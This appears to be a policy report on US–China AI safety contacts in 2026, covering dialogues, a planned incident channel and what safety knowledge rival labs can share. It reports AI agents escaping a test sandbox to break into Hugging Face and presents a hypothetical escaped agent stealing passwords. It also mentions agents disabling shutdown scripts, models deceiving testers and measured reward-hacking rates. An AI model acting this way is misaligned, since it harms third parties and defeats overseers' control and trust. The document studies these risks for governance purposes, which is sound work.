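In Beijing they agreed on red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its makers. In Shanghai they called on developers to give assurances that their models are safe, on the world to adopt verifiable red lines, and on funders to invest in AI that is safe by design. They also wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts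 to control them, whereas earlier statements had described such risks as largely in the future.

Two of the signatories in Shanghai had company ties. Zhu Yibo is a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Dan Hendrycks advises the US developer xAI, but his main job is running the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. This is the closest thing on record to people from a Chinese and a US developer meeting in person and endorsing the same statement on loss of control. It falls well short of an agreement between the companies, because an adviser cannot commit xAI to anything and neither company is known to have adopted the statement.

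The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after that meeting ended. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance there, up from 15 the year before. In a conversation on the main stage, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Harry Shum, a former senior executive at Microsoft, agreed that China and the US needed to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Schmidt proposed red lines and exchanges of personnel, while Shum suggested joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics. Because both had left those companies, they could speak more freely than current executives but had much less power to act on what they said. Concordia AI's account of the main sessions lists no speakers representing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

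Staff from both countries' companies may have met at a smaller event that week. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Some participants came from industry. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies from both countries were represented.

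The 2026 conference had 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The main speakers at Concordia AI's own forum on frontier and agent safety were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official; Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy; Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab; and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. None of them represented a US company. More than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, civil society and industry attended a Tsinghua forum on 18 July, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), though "industry" could mean anyone from a model developer to a consultant.

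Chinese developers did take part in safety discussions that year. Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society who attended, saw leading developers in technical workshops and international dialogues alongside Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua and the standards bodies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also gives an example of a US company's idea reaching a Chinese audience in Shanghai through a think-tank analyst. During a panel on international cooperation, Triolo described a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes rules for its own members.

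### Fourteen rounds without companies

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have a long-running unofficial dialogue. It began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The dialogue continued through a pandemic, two changes of US president and several sets of chip controls, averaging about one round every six months.

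The two sides have each published research reports, including three on terminology. A shared vocabulary is useful because a single Chinese word means both safety and security. Tsinghua's glossary of AI risks appears to be part of this work. Xiao, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, says Track 2 dialogues between the two countries have also covered AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures (steps that make each side's behaviour easier for the other to predict).

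Xiao's main argument for such talks is that they can help clear up misunderstandings. If an AI system in one country malfunctions and damages a network in the other, officials may mistake it for an attack. People who have met regularly for years have a better chance of explaining what happened, and they may know whom to call. The argument is reasonably convincing, although Xiao helps run the dialogue and naturally thinks well of it.

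Her colleague Sun describes Track 2 as a channel for think tanks, scholars and retired military officers, who can keep working on risk assessment and crisis decisions when official talks stall. These participants suit a dialogue that deals largely with military AI, but they do not train commercial models and have no test results of their own to exchange. Even if the two sides agreed on a precise definition of an AI agent escaping its sandbox, OpenAI and Moonshot would each still have to adopt it, change their tests and decide whether to report the results.

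The Brookings–Tsinghua series is one of several. A columnist in Jewish World Review says there have been a dozen Track 1.5 and Track 2 discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes some of them. The number of talks shows that both sides find them worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that anyone from a company attends.

### Near misses in 2026

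In 2026, people from the Chinese and US AI industries several times came close to talking directly about safety. In May, several Chinese laboratories hosted US and British AI experts, but accounts of the trip do not establish that US developers took part.

On 23 September, the UN Security Council discussed AI and international security. Two unnamed sources expected DeepSeek to brief the meeting alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One of them said that Moonshot and other Chinese companies had also been invited. The same source said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend, but that plans could still change.

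The Chinese press welcomed the invitation, and Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, quotes Chinese experts who saw it as recognition that AI governance needs Chinese firms. But the article describes what was expected to happen at the meeting. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports speeches by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* adds one by Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Neither mentions a speech by a Chinese company. DeepSeek or Moonshot may have sent a statement or a junior representative, but speeches to diplomats are not really a discussion between companies.

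The following evening, Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among the technology executives at a White House dinner with Presidents Trump and Xi. There is no report of what, if anything, they said to the Chinese delegation about safety.

The clearest contact of the year came in October, when a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) relays Politico's account of the visit in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined other discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not respond to questions.

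Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng said that US researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow the development of advanced AI if the US did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Concordia AI's staff know the field well, but they cannot say what Alibaba or DeepSeek would do. OpenAI staff had to ask an intermediary what Chinese companies think, which suggests that they do not have a good direct channel to those companies.

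Business contacts are much easier to find. In early November, Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited beside Chinese companies at an internet conference in Wuzhen, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Debora Comparin, a standards expert there, suggested that Chinese and US firms could work with Europeans on protocols that let agents from different companies deal with each other securely. An agent that books a hotel through another company's agent needs a way to prove whom it represents, and both companies lose money if a criminal can impersonate it. Such work would affect safety, but Comparin was only proposing it.

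Chinese and US companies may still have held private talks in 2025 or 2026. The press did not report the first Geneva meeting for about six months, so a meeting held this autumn could easily go unreported until next year. Engineers from both countries also read each other's papers and attend the same academic conferences, where their informal conversations go unrecorded. But a regular exchange between safety teams would be hard to keep secret for two years, because it would involve lawyers, managers and probably officials on both sides.

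### The US companies talk among themselves

The US companies do talk directly to each other about safety. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the discussions appeared to be about cooperating on safety rather than agreeing to slow development. Lehane did not think the companies needed an antitrust exemption. He gave few details, but he confirmed the talks while they were still going on, and no named executive has done the same for a meeting between US and Chinese developers.

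A day earlier, China Daily had published an editorial attacking the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow AI development. It compared coordination among their three companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said that a safety framework without China would not be "quite global". The editorial was responding to the public calls, not the talks, which Lehane had not yet disclosed. It also included Musk's company, while Lehane named Google DeepMind instead.

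The complaint still fits the private talks rather well. Any practice that three US companies agree on could later become an international standard, without Chinese companies having had any part in writing it. Another reason for Chinese suspicion is how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that by April 2026 the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect Chinese competitors that distil their models. That would make it hard for a Chinese company to join.

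China Daily's objection is a weaker explanation for why Chinese companies are missing. The heads of leading Chinese developers have rarely spoken in public about AI that deceives people or escapes control, and Reuters observed that they stayed largely silent after the US debate intensified in September. People Graylin met in Shanghai told him that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. If so, a US safety researcher who wanted to compare notes on deceptive models with a Chinese laboratory might have been able to talk only to its legal department. ByteDance set up a safety department in October, which gives US companies a more obvious counterpart.

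Chinese executives may have stayed silent for reasons other than indifference. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A Chinese executive who endorsed Amodei's call to slow down would be siding with a US competitor whom the state press had just accused of seeking profit. Amodei made such an endorsement harder still on 30 November, when he renewed his call for safety laws and backed tighter US export controls in the same essay, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports.

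Government meetings could bring the companies together, but in the summer of 2026 these meetings were mostly separate. The G7, a group of rich democracies, seated the heads of frontier AI companies with national leaders at its summit in Évian, France, while China was preparing its own gatherings in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* treats this split as a sign of how far the US and China have drifted apart.

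### What the contacts changed

The Seoul commitments probably had the most traceable effect. Seven months after Zhipu signed them, CAICT organised a similar domestic pledge, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies that had never signed in Seoul signed it. CAICT could have copied the public Seoul text without any private conversation. The commitments changed what companies promised much more than what they published, since there were only 31 safety results among 857 Chinese releases.

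The scientists' dialogues may have had a similar influence. Participants set out red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. That July, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab proposed yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference, and in 2025 his lab built them into its risk framework. CnAISDA's organisers also proposed red lines at its launch in Paris, and two of its leading figures, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, regularly attended the dialogues. The timing and shared participants make it quite plausible that the idea spread through these meetings. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies based on risk thresholds in 2023, and researchers in Shanghai could have taken the idea from those.

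No change in any company's policy, testing or spending can be traced to the Geneva meetings. They may still have been useful. An OpenAI scientist who learned that Tsinghua professors worried about the same failures might have argued differently inside the company afterward, perhaps without anyone, including the scientist, recognizing the meetings' influence.

The most practical help between the two industries in 2026 came without talks, when Hugging Face downloaded a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It used that model because comparable US tools had tighter restrictions, as Delangue told the Security Council. Western testers can also examine Kimi or DeepSeek models without asking the developers, but Chinese testers cannot examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models this way. Talks therefore matter most for information that cannot be downloaded, such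 as a laboratory's failed safety experiments, unreported incidents and plans for its next model.

These are also things that companies would discuss only in private, which makes such talks hard to judge. Secrecy lets a Chinese engineer admit a problem without embarrassing an employer or alarming an official, but it also means outsiders must rely on participants' accounts. Participants often organized the meeting or hope to be invited to the next one, so they have good reason to call it constructive.

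Honest participants can also come away with different impressions. After the 2026 Shanghai conference, Graylin wrote that loss of control was still largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities and that proposals centred on it would probably fail. Triolo, who attended the same conference, reported a "major evolution in thinking" on safety. They had probably listened to different people, since Graylin relied on contacts in companies and near regulators, while Triolo concentrated on safety institutes and evaluators. A US company planning to approach a Chinese rival would have been too hopeful or too gloomy if it had only one of their accounts. Conveners could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing the agenda and a list of the organisations present a year after each meeting, without revealing who said what.

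## What do the government talks of 2026 ask of companies?

In September 2026 the US and China held their first official talks on AI risks in more than two years and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Such a channel could carry warnings between rival companies that do not talk directly. The announced terms give companies no task, even though companies train and run the models that the warnings would concern. One US proposal would give them a large task by asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves", but the only known source for the proposal is anonymous.

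### The talks before 2026

The two governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Woodside, near San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi had seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI. The two sides sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the newspaper that Chinese officials there dismissed US worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing considers an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any US proposal to limit a capability.

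In November 2024, in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The understanding placed no obligations on commercial laboratories. The Geneva channel ended when Donald Trump replaced Biden, which Asia Society attributes mainly to staffing. Diplomats and White House generalists ran the channel, and no institution that could test or regulate frontier models had a stake in continuing it.

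### Why the governments wanted an incident channel

Anthropic's Mythos brought the subject back because its ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. They quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

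Such a protocol would depend on companies, because they decide who can use a model. A US company with a closed model could comply by checking its customers more carefully, but a Chinese company that publishes its weights might have to stop, which would be a far bigger change to its business. Neither government has said whether it had this in mind.

Bessent thought that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They took about 18 weeks, and by then officials had a real incident to consider. On 11–13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Both companies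 are based in the US, but if the victim had been in Shanghai, Chinese officials could have spent that week wondering whether the US government was attacking them.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles economic talks, in New York. Bessent said afterward that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* (Global Times) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two men lead the new dialogue and held its first session during that week's trade consultations. The same officials therefore handle both AI safety and tariffs, and a trade dispute could easily crowd out the AI agenda.

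Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported the same two results but called the subject "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to machines cleverer than people.

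The missing details matter more than the two names. The White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. A company that discovered an escaped agent the next morning could not have told from the announcement whether this qualified or whom to call.

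Trump also played down the subject. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, citing the Russian broadcaster RT, reports him as saying that he and Xi spent little time on AI, that most of that time went on the new name, and that the US would not share its advances because it was so far ahead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Neither sounded ready to write joint rules for companies.

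### What came of the November session

The governments had promised another session by the end of November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that he had said in September that officials would use their meeting in Shenzhen to discuss how to communicate about incidents.

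Trump, joined by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

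The presidents discussed AI, and the leader of the US side of the dialogue was in the room. It is unconfirmed whether Bessent and He also held the separate session they had promised. News accounts of the trip from 20 and 21 November list no participants for such a session and report no incident protocol or exchange of testing methods.

After returning to Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", a clear change from September, when he had said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there were no details on what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. They could eventually bind every frontier developer or none.

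According to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the other result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This mainly concerns armed forces, though it would also affect companies that sell them AI. In the same interview, he said that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A US laboratory could reasonably conclude that the government wants it to prioritise winning over exchanging safety practices.

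The firmest demands on companies that week had little to do with safety. Trump said he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese customers' ability to rent advanced chips located outside China.

### The plan for laboratories to police themselves

The source for the self-policing plan is a Reuters report of 7 September, which appears in Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Reuters had two anonymous sources for the coming talks, but only one told it that the US had floated a proposal to ask US and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

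A White House official told Reuters there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". Bessent met He on 20 September, so the sources were roughly right about the timing, which makes their account of the plan somewhat more believable but does not confirm it. After the New York meeting Bessent spoke of a notification system between governments, and the White House later announced only the dialogue and the channel. The US may have dropped the plan, saved it for a later session or never formally put it to China.

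The plan is also limited to cyberattacks, so a laboratory could join without disclosing that its model had deceived testers or given useful advice on a pathogen.

Reuters' source did not explain how the plan would work. Any serious version would require each laboratory to do at least four things:

- Monitor its own agents during tests, and the customers who use its models, closely enough to notice an attack.
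- Report incidents above a threshold that laboratories in both countries have agreed on.
- Name someone who can receive a warning at any hour and has the authority to shut an agent down.
- Get clearance from its lawyers, and probably from its government, to give technical details to a foreign competitor.

The Hugging Face case shows how hard the first of these is. OpenAI was running the test and had good reason to watch it, but did not identify its own agents until 20 July. A laboratory cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and under self-policing no outsider would check whether it had looked properly.

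Open-weight models create a further problem because developers cannot monitor copies that others have downloaded. If OpenAI and DeepSeek made the same promise, OpenAI's would therefore cover a much larger share of the use of its models. US officials might conclude that DeepSeek was withholding information when it had nothing to report.

The best argument for self-policing is that governments have little to replace it with. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the US government's deepest expertise in testing frontier models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. China has many agencies with an interest in AI risks but none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier models. Under any agreement, officials who cannot test a model themselves have to rely on its developer.

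### What China has answered

No Chinese reply to the self-policing plan is on record. The closest is an exchange about the wider dialogue at a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, a foreign journalist suggested that the new mechanism looked more like the limited US approach, with its focus on safety and early warnings, than like China's broader one, and asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not address the comparison but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He also said that China would keep in touch with the US through the dialogue between governments, on the basis of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", as paraphrased in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

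Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more specific in May about what reciprocity could mean. According to Concordia AI, she favoured exchanging safety-incident reports, model evaluation methods and red-teaming practices, but said that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks defined by the US alone. Her views are not official policy, but they suggest that self-policing would be much more likely to work if Chinese laboratories helped to write the threshold for reporting than if Washington set the terms alone.

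The plan was also badly timed. On 8 September, the day after Reuters published its story, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil US models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which would almost certainly need to take part in any exchange between laboratories. China called the accusation "groundless".

### Why leaving companies out weakens the channel

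Lim and Kok write that the proposed alert system is missing key elements, including private-sector involvement. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told them that both governments could easily set up such a system, but that it was unclear whether they would use it effectively. He expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage.

Officials can pass on only what companies tell them. The laboratory has the logs of what an agent did, and the victim has the logs of what it accessed. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says that the channel would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He argues that the two sides don't have to trust each other first, only accept that both are vulnerable. This is persuasive for governments, but laboratories also need a counterpart to each of his three elements. For example, officials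 have to know which engineer to call when a warning arrives at night.

Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have been unreliable even without companies involved. When US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Communication during an AI incident would involve at least two more parties.

Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices has a similar weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, mainly to measure hacking ability. The benchmark for those tests is classified, so US officials probably could not share it with China. In the same month, administration officials reportedly told CAISI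 to pause publishing its evaluation reports. The companies therefore hold much of what the US could readily exchange, but the published terms of the dialogue do not include the companies.

Work on nuclear risks offers a model for involving companies. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic and the agency also built classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous requests. They are sharing the method with other US developers through the Frontier Model Forum, while keeping the sensitive tests secret. Asia Society suggests that weapons risks of this kind may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange with China, since neither government wants such capabilities to spread.

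Some US executives have asked for more than their government has arranged. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Both companies sell closed models and can afford extensive testing, so a demanding system would suit them better than it would suit smaller rivals. But their willingness to report is still useful, because they run the agents that would trigger the alerts.

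### A hypothetical break-in

In a hypothetical case, a US laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills over a weekend. The agent escapes its sandbox, enters the network of a payments company in Shanghai and copies the administrators' passwords. The laboratory and the company have never dealt with each other.

| Stage | Who acts | What data passes | Gap in the present arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
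| Detection | The payments company notices strange logins; the laboratory may notice nothing | None yet | No shared standard for how closely laboratories watch their agents |
| Report within China | The payments company tells the Chinese authorities | Times of the logins, the internet addresses they came from, accounts affected | The victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible |
| Warning to the US | Chinese officials use the incident channel | The same traces, and a request to stop the attack | No published threshold, contact or deadline |
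| Search within the US | US officials look for whoever runs the agent | The same traces, sent to laboratories and cloud companies | No agency clearly in charge; no agreed duty for laboratories to answer |
| Reply to China | The laboratory stops the agent and informs US officials, who inform China | Which model it was, what it had been told to do, what it copied, when it stopped | No agreed contents, and no way for China to check them |

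Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, so the second stage would probably work. The third and fourth stages are the weakest. In the Hugging Face case, a week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's finding, although both companies were in the same country and could telephone each other. Going through two governments and an undefined channel would probably take longer.

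If the laboratory instead noticed the escape first, it would have to decide whether to tell Washington, the payments company or nobody. US law may require a report, but the announced agreement with China sets no deadline and does not list what a warning should contain. A direct call to Shanghai would be the fastest way to protect the passwords, but the laboratory would be admitting a break-in to a foreign company without knowing how either government would react. Many lawyers would advise against calling.

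If a Chinese laboratory's agent entered a US hospital's network, the stages would run the other way, but the agent might be running on an open-weight model that a criminal had downloaded. The model's developer would then have no logs and could not stop the agent. The channel could still be useful, because Chinese officials could quickly say that the developer was not operating the agent. US officials would have to rely on that statement unless the hospital's own records pointed to someone else.

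The laboratories and governments could close the worst of these gaps without a treaty. Each laboratory could give its own government a contact who is available day and night. The governments could agree on a short form that records the time of the incident, the internet addresses, the model, whether it was being tested or used by a customer, and whether it had stopped. None of this would reveal how a company trained its model. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, proposed in May that the two countries hold joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. The countries could start with a case like this one, but the laboratories would need to take part, because officials alone could rehearse only the third stage and part of the fifth.

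## What safety knowledge can rival companies share without helping each other compete?

An incident form with a time, an internet address and a model's name does almost nothing to help a competitor build a better product. Most other safety knowledge is harder to share, because it can also improve a rival's model or show attackers a model's weaknesses. Academics share a good deal of it anyway, though they have less to lose than companies do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of US researchers on AI safety papers since 2017, although most US safety papers have no foreign co-author.

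### Three questions for any exchange

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of cooperating with a rival on safety research. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose secrets about other technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. For a company, these risks come down to two questions, and a third is necessary because competitors have reasons to mislead each other:

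- Does the information show how to build a stronger model?
- Does it reveal a weakness that an opponent could use?
- Can the other side check that it is true?

| What the companies share | Helps build a stronger model? | Reveals a usable weakness? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Hardly | Yes, if nobody has repaired the flaw | Partly, from the victim's logs |
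| Risk-management procedures | Hardly | Rarely, if they stay general | The text, but not whether the company follows it |
| Evaluation methods | Sometimes | Mainly in tests on weapons and hacking | Yes, by running them |
| Evaluation results | Indirectly, by showing what is possible | Often | Only with access to the model |
| Safety-training methods | Often | Sometimes | Yes, by training a model, which can be expensive |
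| Ways to verify claims | Hardly | Possibly, about chips and data centres | Yes, if both sides can inspect the tools |

These answers are rough judgements, and details can change them. Bucknall and colleagues compared broader areas and found verification and shared procedures less risky than evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters. They looked only at risks, so their paper does not show which area would do the most good. None of them lists a Chinese institution as an employer, and a Chinese laboratory might rank the risks differently, especially for methods that involve inspecting data centres.

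*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, cites the paper and is somewhat more hopeful. It names certain risk evaluations as an area for cooperation, alongside verification and risk-management standards. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety standards. The comparison is only partly useful, because plane crashes are usually public, while a model that deceives its testers may leave no trace outside the laboratory.

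### Incident notices and procedures

Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals first agree on what an "AI incident" is. The companies would then have to decide how serious an incident must be before they report it, what the report contains and who receives it.

China already has part of such a scheme. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, TC260's 2025 guide to emergency response divides incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. It grades them on four levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, business losses and harm to society. The newsletter suggests countries could learn from each other in this area. However, a joint version would need different categories. "Harmful content" includes information that is illegal in China, which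 a US company would be unlikely to agree to report. The guide also has no category for loss of control, so an agent that disabled its own shutdown script without attacking anyone might not count as an incident.

A notice also has to leave out the details of any unfixed flaw, because attackers could use them. This leaves the recipient with less to check, although a victim can still compare the notice with its own logs.

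Risk-management procedures are easier to share because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues recommend describing outcomes instead of actions. For example, two companies could promise that an operator can always stop an agent within one minute, and neither would have to explain how its stop mechanism works. They could also agree on a standard for protecting model weights from theft while keeping their defences secret. Countries already share international encryption standards but build their own secure systems.

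The difficulty with procedures is political, because governments and companies often use standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese actors promoted internationally and then enforced on foreign firms in China, though they call such misuse the exception. Chinese companies could have the same worry about US plans. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI called on the US in September 2026 to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI. A Chinese developer would want to know who would write the tests before agreeing to take them.

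### Why test methods are easier to share than results

If a US laboratory writes a test of whether AI agents stop when told to, a Chinese laboratory can run it on its own models and find out within days whether the test works, without sharing its scores. The test reveals that the US laboratory worries about agents failing to stop, but that concern is already well known.

Sharing the scores would reveal much more. If the US laboratory reports its unreleased model's scores, its rival learns roughly how capable the next product will be and where that product's safeguards are weak. The rival also cannot confirm the scores without access to the model, so the US laboratory could easily share only the flattering ones.

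Some testing software is already public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a toolkit called Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation publishes Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An international network of safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise. Bucknall and colleagues also see little danger in joint work on tests for monitors, the systems that watch a model for bad behaviour, because these tests do not require measuring the model's own dangerous abilities.

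But they rate evaluations as a whole among the harder areas, mainly because of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers need elicitation to find the worst a model could do, but the same techniques improve products. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability would also help anyone trying to create that ability measure their progress.

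For weapons, sharing the result may therefore be safer than sharing the method. A laboratory can say that its model fell below an agreed threshold without disclosing test questions that contain secret knowledge. The other side would have to trust that claim, unless the two used a secure environment that keeps the test data private. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments suggesting that such an environment is possible.

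Access to unreleased models is a problem even between allies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing Politico's unnamed sources, that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to give new models to the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI's director confirmed separately that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it came out. If British government testers have to wait, a Chinese competitor has almost no chance of getting access before release.

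Outsiders can produce some results once a model is available. The US startup Gray Swan tests models from both countries and publishes the scores. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Gray Swan's tests found a reward hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zhipu's and Moonshot's models were among the worst, but two closed US models did even worse, at 50.9% and 62.8%. An engineer at Zhipu can learn from these scores that some competitors have got much further with the problem, but not how they did it.

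### Obedient models are also more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety method that also improves products. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people prefer answers that refuse dangerous requests, the first model learns to refuse such requests. It also learns to follow ordinary instructions, such as keeping a summary to three sentences, which is much of what customers pay for.

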